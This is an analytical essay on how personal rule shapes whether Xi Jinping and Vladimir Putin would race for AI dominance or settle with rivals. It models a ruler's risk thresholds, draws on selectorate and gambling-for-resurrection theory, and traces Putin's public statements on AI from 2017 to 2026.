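# Personal rule in China and Russia and what Xi and Putin want from AI

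## The choice between racing and settling, and why the ruler matters

China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, both want their countries to be powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Each has ruled for more than a decade, faces no election he could lose, and has taken over decisions that colleagues used to share. What China and Russia do about AI therefore depends unusually heavily on what these two men want, and on what the people around them could do if things went badly.

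Any government with serious AI ambitions faces a broad choice between racing and settling. A state races when it pushes for AI dominance over its rivals and accepts the risk of losing or of an accident. AI dominance means a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the others. A state settles when it accepts limits, or a guaranteed share of AI's benefits, instead of seeking dominance. It can still build and use AI. A settlement might consist of limits on military systems that each side can check, or of a single powerful system that two countries own together. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a paper on AI systems with several owners, points out that two nations that cannot agree on what a shared system should do may prefer to build one each. They then race, and each has less time to make its own system safe.

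A government has to choose between racing and settling before anyone knows whether AI can deliver a lead of that size. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether general AI would upset the nuclear balance between states or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

### The case for settling

Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe who writes on the geopolitics of AI, argues that settling should appeal to nearly everyone. He made this argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and again in an essay of the same name (2024). "Paretotopian" draws on a term from economics, where an outcome is Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

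Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. If the stock grows by half, it is still worth fighting over. Suppose each party held half of the old total. An even split of the new total makes each 1.5 times as rich as before. A party that grabs nine tenths becomes 2.7 times as rich and leaves its rival with less than a third of what the rival started with.

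Drexler treats a thousandfold growth in the stock as a real prospect once AI can automate most work. An even split would then make each party 1,000 times as rich. If one party grabbed nine tenths, it would be 1,800 times as rich, and the loser would still have 200 times its old holdings. Drexler assumes that well-being is logarithmic in resources, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. On that assumption, if failure left a party with only what it has today, it would need a 41% chance of success to prefer a grab to an even split when the stock grows by half, and a 92% chance when it grows a thousandfold. The threshold rises because nearly all the value then comes from getting a decent share at all. A grab also provokes resistance, so Drexler concludes that, after allowing for risk, "the gains from attempting to grab everything are negative."

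An ordinary citizen can reason the same way with smaller numbers, which are invented here to show the method. Settling gives her 50 times today's consumption for certain. Racing gives her 100 times if her country wins and 10 times if it loses. At even odds, racing yields 55 times on average, more than settling. A citizen who valued every extra unit of consumption equally would race whenever her country's chance of winning was above 44%.

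With logarithmic utility (utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to someone) she needs much better odds. If p is the chance of winning, racing is the better choice only when

p ln 100 + (1 − p) ln 10 > ln 50.

Subtracting ln 10 from both sides leaves p ln 10 > ln 5, so racing makes sense for her only if p, her chance of winning, exceeds ln 5 / ln 10, or about 70%. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed consumption level of about 32 times today's.

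The 70% is sensitive to the assumptions, above all to what happens to the loser:

| Assumption | Chance of winning needed to race |
|---|---|
| Winner gets 100, loser 10, settlement gives 50 | 70% |
| Loser is no better off than today (1) | 85% |
| Loser does almost as well as under a settlement (40) | 24% |
| As in the first row, plus a 5% risk of an accident that cuts consumption to a tenth of today's | 84%, if no accident happens |

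Accidents matter so much because anyone who races also puts everyone else at risk. An essay in TIME compares developing AI to being in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Each person may think he can sprint more carefully than his neighbor, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in.

What would happen to the loser is harder to determine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states choosing between racing and cooperating, and counts a decisive defeat by a rival as being as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI that has escaped human control. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them. If defeat looks survivable, racing can become somewhat more tempting, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. In the table, too, racing requires less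 confidence when the loser fares better.

Drexler also assumes the logarithm rather than measuring it. He notes that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million a year. If so, the value of wealth flattens out faster than a logarithm, which strengthens his case, at least for wealth. But he admits that wealth is only part of it, and writes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic."

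### Citizens do not decide

That admission matters here because rulers make the choice. A ruler already has every comfort money can buy, so fifty times today's consumption would mean little to him personally, and a hundred times hardly more. He can still win or lose his office, his physical safety and his rank among other rulers. Unlike extra money, these keep their value to him, because he is either in office or out of it and only one state can come first.

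The private payoff of an outcome is what it is worth to the ruler himself rather than to the country. The TIME essay draws a similar line within the technology industry. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors after fame and fortune may care a great deal. Diplomatic texts sometimes show the difference among heads of state. On 19 November 2026 Xi and Putin met the US president, Donald Trump, in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), the declaration from that meeting held that state officials should have immunity from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. Putin benefits personally because the court seeks his arrest, though the passage may also suit Washington, which has imposed sanctions on the court.

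So we can't simply apply the citizen's 70% to a ruler. But rulers aren't necessarily keener to race than their citizens, since a ruler might value a settlement that kept him safe in office more than any victory.

How far a ruler can pursue his own interests depends on who else has a say. Under personalist rule, one person rather than a party or an army controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Such rule is a matter of degree, and even a very powerful ruler relies on generals, security chiefs and senior officials. The ruling elite are the people whose support he needs to stay in office and who could in principle remove him. Elite punishment is what they may do to him after a failure, ranging from removal or exile to prison or death. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964 and let him live on as a pensioner. In Romania, a military tribunal had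 Nicolae Ceaușescu shot within days of the army abandoning him in December 1989. If the elite can still punish him, the ruler himself suffers some of the consequences of a failed gamble; otherwise, he may be able to leave them all to the country.

Xi is 73. He became general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012 and president the following March. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. His third five-year term as party leader began in October 2022 and runs until the party congress due in autumn 2027. His third term as president ends in March 2028.

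Putin, at 74, is a year older than Xi and has been in power much longer. He became prime minister in August 1999 and acting president on the last day of that year. He was president until 2008, prime minister again until 2012, and has been president ever since. His fifth presidential term began in May 2024 and ends in 2030.

### Where the three states stand

The United States leads in AI, China follows some months behind, and Russia is a long way back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed," with the best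 American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). These findings differ partly because they use different units, and a small difference in score can amount to months of work. But the index also shows the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025, which conflicts with Epoch AI's record, probably because the two rely on different tests. Russia has its own models, such as YandexGPT and the bank Sber's GigaChat, but lacks the hardware to compete. Its supercomputers have dropped out of the world's top hundred, and its factories can mass-produce only chips of 90 nanometers and above, far behind the leading edge, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *消失的大国* ("The Vanished Great Power," 2026). The industry was already short of chips and electricity when Ukrainian drones struck Sber and Yandex data centers in October 2026. Those sites held roughly 11%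 of the country's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

On these figures, a Chinese citizen who applied the 70% rule would want to settle, and a Russian one even more so. An American might also hesitate to race. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argues that no state can justify much confidence in winning, because some research is secret, AI is speeding up its own development in unpredictable directions, and governments do not know what their rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. He also warns that a state that believes it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones, so coming close to victory would itself be dangerous. The American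 lead since 2023 suggests that the race is somewhat more predictable than he argues, but that lead is only seven months, which is far from dominance.

A state that is behind also worries about the terms of a settlement. In the worked example, the citizen gets 50 from settling, but a country that bargains from weakness may get less, or the limits may freeze it in second place. China is in a similar position with nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and The Korea Times notes that this gives China less motivation to accept limits.

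Predicting what Xi or Putin will choose requires knowing, among other things, what each man would gain from winning and what would happen to him if he lost. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but it is unclear what he would personally gain, since he already rules Russia. The consequences of losing depend on whether members of the ruling elite could punish him and whether they would dare.

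A ruler's choice also depends on what he believes his odds are, and his estimate may be far from the real odds. After the Shenzhen meeting, Putin told reporters that Russia has a global advantage in AI, according to the state outlet RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He may not believe it, but a ruler who did would take gambles that a better-informed one would not.

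Finally, the choice depends on whether the ruler trusts a deal. We assumed the citizen was certain to get 50 from settling, but no real agreement is certain to hold. Suppose there is one chance in five that the other side breaks the settlement and leaves her with the loser's 10. The chance of winning at which she should race then falls from 70% to 56%, and it keeps falling the more she expects the other side to cheat.

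## How a ruler's private payoff changes the calculation

The citizen's 70% threshold came from how much she could expect to consume. A ruler's threshold has to come from something he still cares about, and the simplest candidate is staying in office. A model built on little more than that produces very different results for two rulers whose countries are in identical positions.

### Office as the stake

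Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to the ruler and losing it is worth 0. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) uses the same scale to explain why leaders start wars and refuse to end them. It assumes that leaders care only about keeping office, so the value of any choice is the chance of still being in power afterward.

Suppose a ruler who settles keeps office with probability s. No deal is perfectly safe for him, since the other side may cheat or his own generals may resent the terms, so s is somewhat below 1. If he races, he wins with probability p. Victory keeps him in office and brings a bonus, g, which is the personal value of supremacy: he outranks every other ruler, and no foreign power can threaten him. If he loses the race, he also loses office with probability d, so defeat is worth 1 − d to him on average. He therefore races when

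p(1 + g) + (1 − p)(1 − d) > s.

Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even chance of winning, p*, above which he races:

p* = (s − 1 + d) / (g + d).

The fraction divides how much better off the ruler is settling than losing by how much better off he is winning than losing. The citizen's 70% was the same ratio, but with her payoff measured by the logarithm of her consumption instead of by holding office.

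Suppose s = 0.95 and g = 0.5. These numbers, like the others used for the ruler below, are illustrative; nobody has measured them for Xi or Putin. If the ruling elite cannot punish failure, d might be 0.1, and the break-even chance of winning is 0.05 / 0.6, or about 8%. If the elite can punish failure, d might be 0.8, and the break-even chance is 0.75 / 1.3, or about 58%. If both rulers have a 30% chance of winning, the first races and the second settles, although their countries face identical prospects. The first ruler risks very little himself, because he has a 90% chance of surviving defeat and a 95% chance of surviving a settlement, while his country bears nearly all the harm from losing.

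The 8% threshold is sensitive to the small gap between 95% and 90%. The table shows how the threshold changes when one input varies and the others stay the same.

| Change from the starting numbers | Elite cannot punish (d = 0.1) | Elite can punish (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 58% |
| Settling is perfectly safe (s = 1) | 17% | 62% |
| Settling is a little riskier (s = 0.9) | 0% | 54% |
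| Supremacy has no personal value (g = 0) | 50% | 94% |
| Supremacy is worth twice as much as office (g = 2) | 2% | 27% |

At s = 0.9, settling is as dangerous to the unpunished ruler as losing, so he races whatever his odds of winning. The same change in s hardly affects the choice of a ruler who fears his elite.

Even a ruler who has little to fear at home won't race if his chances are bad enough. With a 2% chance of winning and d = 0.1, racing is worth 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.912, less than the 0.95 he gets from settling. This matters for any state far behind the leaders. But the difference is only about 4% of the value of office, so a slightly worse deal would make racing the better choice.

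### Why some rulers survive failure

Political scientists have long argued that d differs between political systems. The best-known version of this argument is *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow. The book distinguishes the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, which is the smallest set of people whose support he needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult population and the winning coalition is roughly half the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition a central committee or a smaller group.

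*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, argues that the size of a leader's coalition determines how he buys support. A leader with $10 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $10 million each, and they would forgive him a great deal. Divided among 50 million voters, the same money comes to $200 each, so he would do better to spend it on roads or defense, which benefit all of them at once. Leaders therefore rely on private rewards when their coalition is small and need policies that work when it is large.

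A failed policy is therefore more dangerous to a leader who depends on many voters than to one who depends on a few cronies. Voters get little from a leader except good policy, so they have no reason to keep one whose policy has failed. Cronies who are still being paid have a reason to stay loyal, especially when the selectorate is large and any of them could be replaced, since a new ruler might leave them out. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) applies this to war, arguing that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war effort than autocrats do because leaders with large coalitions need success to stay in power. Some statistical studies of past conflicts also find that leaders with small coalitions are less selective about their odds of winning.

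A review from the Independent Institute calls the book's analysis persuasive, but says it sometimes seems to explain historical events after the fact instead of deducing them from the model. A more specific difficulty here is that a small coalition isn't necessarily a weak one. Only a few colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964, and their small number probably made it easier to conspire. A party leadership that shares power and a circle of frightened courtiers may be the same size, yet d could be 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The difference depends on whether the members hold power that the ruler can't take away, so personalization is a better guide to d than the number of members.

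A state that achieved AI dominance might also topple any ruler who had raced against it, even one whose own elite would have forgiven him. If d rises to 0.9 for that reason, such a ruler needs a 61% chance of winning. His grip on his own country no longer protects him, so he becomes as cautious as a ruler with a powerful elite.

How likely that is depends on how decisive the race is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) If they are right, a ruler with nuclear weapons and a loyal elite can expect to survive defeat, and d drops back toward 0.1. But victory would then probably be worth less to him too. If g shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, his threshold is 25%, well above the original 8%.

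### Gambling for resurrection

Settling may not be as safe for a ruler as we have assumed so far. If he has promised his country greatness, or has already sunk years and lives into a contest, his elite may treat a compromise as surrender. Suppose settling leaves him only a 40% chance of keeping office (s = 0.4), with d still at 0.8. His threshold falls from 58% to 0.2 / 1.3, or about 15%, because he is likely to lose office whether he settles or loses the race, while winning could keep him in power.

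Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for a leader who keeps fighting a losing war because he would lose office if he stopped, even when a well-informed public would want the war to end. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace this behavior to the public knowing much less than its leader about whether a war makes sense, which forces it to judge him by how the war turns out. The threat of removal after a bad outcome deters leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on. Downs and Rocke point out that judging leaders by outcomes can also lead the public to remove a well-meaning leader who made the best decision available.

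Goemans and Fey reach a similar result without any secrets. In their model, a leader stays in power if more than half of the people who choose leaders support him, and each person's support depends on how the dispute ends. Suppose there are 200 such people, the outcome is scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and each person's chance of supporting the leader equals the score. Their formula gives a leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 about an 8% chance of staying in power. A coin toss between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises his chance to about 46%, because 0.6 would give him a 92% chance and 0.2 is hardly worse for him than 0.4. For a leader already heading for 0.6, a coin toss between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut his chance from 92% to 54%. Neither leader likes risk for its own sake, and the first gambles only because he will probably lose power otherwise.

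One historical case is Germany at the turn of 1917. Its leaders needed peace terms good enough to satisfy their supporters at home, and Britain would not offer them. They launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

An elite that could remove a ruler for losing could also remove him for giving in, so a strong elite does not necessarily make him careful. In the model, once his chance of surviving a settlement falls to about 31%, a ruler who fears his elite is as willing to race as one who doesn't. The threat of punishment restrains him only as long as the elite would accept a deal. The terms of a settlement, and how he can present them at home, may therefore matter as much to him as the balance of computing power.

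### Accidents and the loser's fear

A race could also end with no winner. Let q be the chance that racing causes an accident that kills everyone, the ruler included, and suppose for now that settling removes the danger. The race side of the inequality then shrinks by the factor 1 − q:

(1 − q)[p(1 + g) + (1 − p)(1 − d)] > s.

For the unpunished ruler with an even chance of winning, the expression in brackets is 1.2. He does better by not racing when 1.2(1 − q) drops below 0.95, or once q exceeds about 21%. This threshold is remarkably high because the calculation treats death as no worse than dismissal, though most rulers would presumably rather be forced to retire, as Khrushchev was, than die. If death has a value of −1, as far below losing office as losing office is below keeping it, he stops racing once q exceeds about 11%.

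*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same danger with two states. Each state either races toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe. With q at 15%, the unpunished ruler's threshold rises from 8% to 36%, and the punishable ruler's from 58% to 71%.

The results Roussel and colleagues reach depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. By their formulas, a state whose rival is pausing will also pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the rival is racing, the ratio has to be at least about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues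 can reach such ratios because a state can lose its whole population, which is far more than it could gain by winning. A ruler who cares only about himself has just one life and one office to lose, so a pause is harder to justify to him than to his country. The researchers acknowledge that they treat each nation as a single rational actor, although the people inside it play "nested games" of their own.

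Settling may not remove the danger either. If others keep racing and an accident is just as likely whatever the ruler does, the factor 1 − q multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so his threshold returns to 8% however large q is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows formally that a cost of catastrophe drops out of the decision to race when all players bear it alike. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that companies may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. It is probably more realistic to assume that a settlement reduces the danger without removing it. If a settlement still leaves a 10% chance of disaster, the unpunished ruler with even odds gives up racing only when the risk from racing exceeds about 29%.

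The cancellation is most likely to apply to a state that is behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies and assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. The company that is behind can therefore race to catch up without adding to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, warnings about accidents should matter more to whichever country is ahead.

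*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes private liability as a remedy, meaning a penalty that falls on the player who takes the risk. Punishment by a ruler's own elite is one such penalty. The threat of it can deter him from risking a failure that the elite would survive, but not from risking an accident that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to punish him.

Most of these models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so taking care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without disaster.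 If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, each can work out how much care to take. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of finishing first by the size of the cut divided by μ. What it gains by winning is its safety level times e. Against that, the cut adds to the risk of disaster in the one case in n (where n is the number of teams) that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

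safety = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams hate each other only half as much, it falls to zero. Knowledge makes things worse: when two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the risk goes from 50% to 67%.

The loser's payoff of 1 − e plays the same role as the ruler's 1 − d but has the opposite effect. Fear of losing makes a team cut more corners, whereas it makes a ruler wait for better odds before he races. The teams behave differently because they cannot settle. One of them will win, and a team can only reduce the chance that the winner is a rival. A ruler is in the same position when no deal is on offer. If staying out of the race means losing it, settling is worth only as much to him as defeat (s =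 1 − d), so he races at any odds. Fear of punishment then makes him hurry, as it makes democratic leaders spend more on their wars. A powerful elite may therefore make a ruler more willing to negotiate but also more dangerous if negotiations fail.

### What the model leaves out

Each side has options besides racing and settling. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each can choose any speed, from stopping completely to going as fast as possible, and change it at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome in which each side responds only to the current state of play. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader can wait for safety research to catch up even without a treaty. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add carefully designed deterrence as another alternative to racing.

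A ruler might also sign an agreement and cheat. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the first state to break a deal has about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other side notices quickly, and a much better chance if it doesn't. Quick detection would therefore deter the punishable ruler, who needs a 58% chance of winning, but not the unpunished ruler, who needs only 8%.

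No one knows p, either. A ruler who is merely unsure of it can still use the inequality. If he thinks his chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, he can act on the average, 11%. But the inequality can give the wrong answer if his belief is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 5% and flattering reports have persuaded him that it is 15%. The unpunished ruler now races when, by his own standards, he should have settled, while the same mistake doesn't change the decision of a ruler who needs 58%. The unpunished ruler probably also hears more flattery, since few people will contradict a man they can't remove.

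The bonus g is even harder to estimate. No outsider can observe what supremacy is worth to a ruler, and his speeches are a poor guide because he can easily exaggerate. Some of what he wants from AI, such as better surveillance of his own population, he could have without beating anyone, so it doesn't belong in g. As the table shows, raising g from 0 to 2 lowers the unpunished ruler's threshold from 50% to 2%, so no particular percentage deserves much trust. But the order of the two rulers doesn't depend on g, because raising d always raises the threshold as long as s is below 1 and everything else is equal.

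Finally, a ruler may care about his country. Put the national outcome on the citizen's scale, where victory is worth 1, a settlement 0.7 and defeat 0, and let w be the weight he gives it beside his own office. His threshold becomes

p* = (s − 1 + d + 0.7w) / (g + d + w).

With w = 0.5, he cares half as much about whether his country wins or loses as about whether he keeps his job. The unpunished ruler then needs a 36% chance of winning, up from 8%, and the punishable ruler needs 61%, up from 58%, so this kind of patriotism makes the most difference when nobody can punish the ruler. But if he believes that a settlement would leave his country permanently subordinate, he will value the settlement at much less than 0.7, and his concern for the nation will give him another reason to race.

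## What Putin said about AI in 2017 and since

In 2017 Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and people have quoted the sentence ever since as proof that he wants to race for supremacy. He also said several other things on that occasion, and he has returned to the subject almost every year. Over that time he has talked less about ruling the world and more about not depending on anyone else.

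### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

On 1 September 2017, the Day of Knowledge holiday that opens the Russian school year, Putin gave an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. The lesson was partly a careers event, with videos about nuclear icebreakers, Arctic shipping, telemedicine and a launch site for super-heavy rockets, and Putin urged the pupils to choose a profession early.

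The Kremlin's official English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), covers Putin's opening remarks, which are mostly about competition and do not mention AI. He told the pupils that some countries have far more people than Russia, or better technology and administration, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He added that he meant competitors, not enemies, since a holiday was no time for sad things.

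News agencies' translations of Putin's remark about AI differ slightly. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, quotes the version from the state outlet RT, in which the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world." Just before that, Putin called AI the future of all humankind and spoke of "threats that are difficult to predict." He then said that nobody should have a monopoly. AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017) translates this as "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position," while in the American news site GantNews's version he wants to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands." Finally, he promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology.

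These versions agree on the substance. The Russian phrase that became famous is *vlastelin mira*, "lord" or "master" of the world, so "ruler" is a fair translation, if less colorful. AP's opening sentence goes a little further than the quotation. AP wrote that Putin said whoever reaches a "breakthrough" will dominate the world, but he spoke of leading, which need not depend on a single discovery.

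Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender, according to AAP's *Putin: Leader in AI will rule world* (2017).

### Ambition, fear or a pep talk

Some news outlets reported that Putin intended to use AI to take over the world, but Meyer points out that he did not say that. His sentence was about whoever leads in AI, and he then warned against a monopoly and offered to share.

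Still, the ambitious reading has some merit. Anyone who believes that the leader in AI will rule the world must care who leads, and Putin did imagine Russia in the lead. His offer to share is also less generous than it sounds. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, builds power reactors in countries such as Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and often supplies the fuel and servicing, but Russia does not share its warheads. If it shared AI the same way, its customers would get something useful and come to depend on Moscow for it, while Russia kept the most powerful systems for itself.

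Fear of being dominated fits the full text better. It explains the unpredictable threats, the objection to a monopoly and the opening remarks about richer and more advanced competitors. But Russia had little prospect of a monopoly in 2017, so Putin gave up nothing by opposing one. A ruler who wants a monopoly but doubts he can get it will object to anyone else's just as strongly as a ruler who dislikes monopolies on principle. Putin may also have had both motives, since a contest whose winner rules the world gives a ruler reason both to want victory and to fear defeat.

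Putin may only have been encouraging teenagers to study computer science. Economists and political scientists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and so prove little about his intentions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Putin is set on AI dominance. If he would have made the remark to schoolchildren either way, hearing it leaves the estimate at 30%. If a ruler set on dominance would certainly have made it, and any other ruler would have had a 50% chance of making it, the estimate rises to 46%.

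Expensive actions are better evidence than speeches, because few rulers would spend heavily on something they did not want. Suppose Russia spent several percent of its national income on AI computing centers, year after year. If a ruler set on dominance had an 80% chance of doing that and any other ruler only a 10% chance, the same observer's estimate that Russia's ruler is set on dominance would rise from 30% to 77%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

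A leader's statements can be informative even when they don't commit him to anything, if he has no reason to mislead or if what he says is inconvenient for him. They also have consequences when subordinates treat them as orders, as they often do under personalist rule. After Putin discussed AI at the Valdai Club, an annual forum on foreign policy, in November 2024, the education ministry rewrote the following Monday's "patriotic" lesson so that pupils in grades 8 to 11 would study his words. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the government had never before changed these lessons in the middle of a term because of a presidential speech.

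In May 2019 Putin repeated the sentence he had told children in Yaroslavl, this time at a meeting on AI policy, where he said that anyone who secured a *monopoly* in AI would become ruler of the world. So he probably meant what he said in 2017, at least about how much was at stake. But the policy conclusion he gave the meeting was that Russia had to ensure its technological sovereignty, and self-reliance is a much smaller goal than dominance.

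### From the first strategy to the task force

In October 2019 Putin signed a national AI strategy running to 2030, which made AI a matter for the whole government. At a later conference session reported by HSE, a Moscow university, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the president wanted Russia to lead the world both in creating AI and in applying it widely.

Putin makes most of his statements about AI at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow run by Sber, the state-controlled bank that also builds GigaChat. At the 2020 conference he called AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward. He agreed that it carried risks, but said they depended on how carefully people used it, as with nuclear energy. The extracts in *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Man Must Control Machines") come from the transcript of that session.

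After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut off exports of advanced chips, and foreign technology companies left Russia. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* describes Putin warning at the November 2023 conference that the West must not be allowed to monopolize AI, and promising a much more ambitious strategy. He also complained that Western systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. He signed the revised strategy in February 2024, and at that year's conference he said Russia would develop AI with its partners in BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, India and China.

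In November 2025 Putin asked for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models, which produce text and images. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he called such models vital to Russian sovereignty because they can influence the views of whole nations. He applied the idea of sovereignty to values as well as technology. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* quotes him as saying that generative models shape people's worldviews and, in the end, "the semantic space of entire countries."

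Putin still described a competition. In TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*, he observes that leading countries, and not just large companies, now compete to have their own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. But several countries can succeed at once in that kind of competition, just as several countries can have national airlines.

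The instructions he gave that day were mostly economic. He told the government and regional leaders to draw up a plan for introducing generative AI in every industry and region. TASS's *Putin orders creation of national plan for implementation of generative AI* (2025) also cites the strategy's target for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion rubles to Russia's economy by 2030.

### The statements of 2026

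On 10 April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting about AI and national defense. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he demanded that Russian products be as sovereign as possible and that foundation models be developed and trained without relying on foreign software libraries at any stage. He also wanted agencies to demonstrate working systems in public instead of submitting paper reports, which suggests that he doubted some of the reports.

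Taken literally, the demand is extreme, because developers almost everywhere, including in China, train models with free software that American companies originally wrote. AI sovereignty, a state's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign models, chips or firms, is a matter of degree, and no country has it completely. Russia has also looked for partners abroad. The announcement of an AI alliance in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, followed in May.

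Talking to young teachers and students in Novosibirsk that August, Putin worried that AI might divide people into an intellectual elite and those "who just press buttons and don't think about anything." He said the second group's gray matter would gradually shrink. NeMoskva's *"Gray matter is shrinking"* (2026) also reports that he asked a young scientist what threats AI poses to people. He evidently takes some of the dangers seriously, but the ones he describes come from careless users, hostile states or lazy minds. He does not dwell on AI escaping human control in any of these speeches, and he has given little sign of fearing the kind of accident that could deter a ruler from racing to develop AI even if no one would punish him.

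Meanwhile, Russian diplomats built a campaign around the complaint about monopoly. Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) reports that in July Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said AI should serve all countries, not a narrow circle of states and corporations. In November a committee of the United Nations General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution that made the same point and called for better access to the technology for developing countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) presents this as a victory over Western opposition. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, so fewer than half of the participating countries supported it.

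The draft explicitly excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding, but Russia still left out the military uses of AI, which it values for the war in Ukraine, while asking others to spread the civilian benefits, in which it is behind. SecurityLab's *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных* (2026) ("Neural Networks Should Not Be the Privilege of a Chosen Few") describes the dispute between Russia and the United States over the text.

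Putin gave his fullest recent account of the subject at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, a week after claiming in Shenzhen that Russia had a global advantage in AI. According to RIA Novosti's *Путин призвал добиваться независимости ИИ-технологий в России* (2026), he said Russia must never again be in a situation where someone abroad presses a button and everything stops working. He considered it just as dangerous for foreign suppliers to secretly use their software for their own purposes. He said Russia had been cut off before, when "our partners simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position, but he did not mention that they left because of the invasion of Ukraine.

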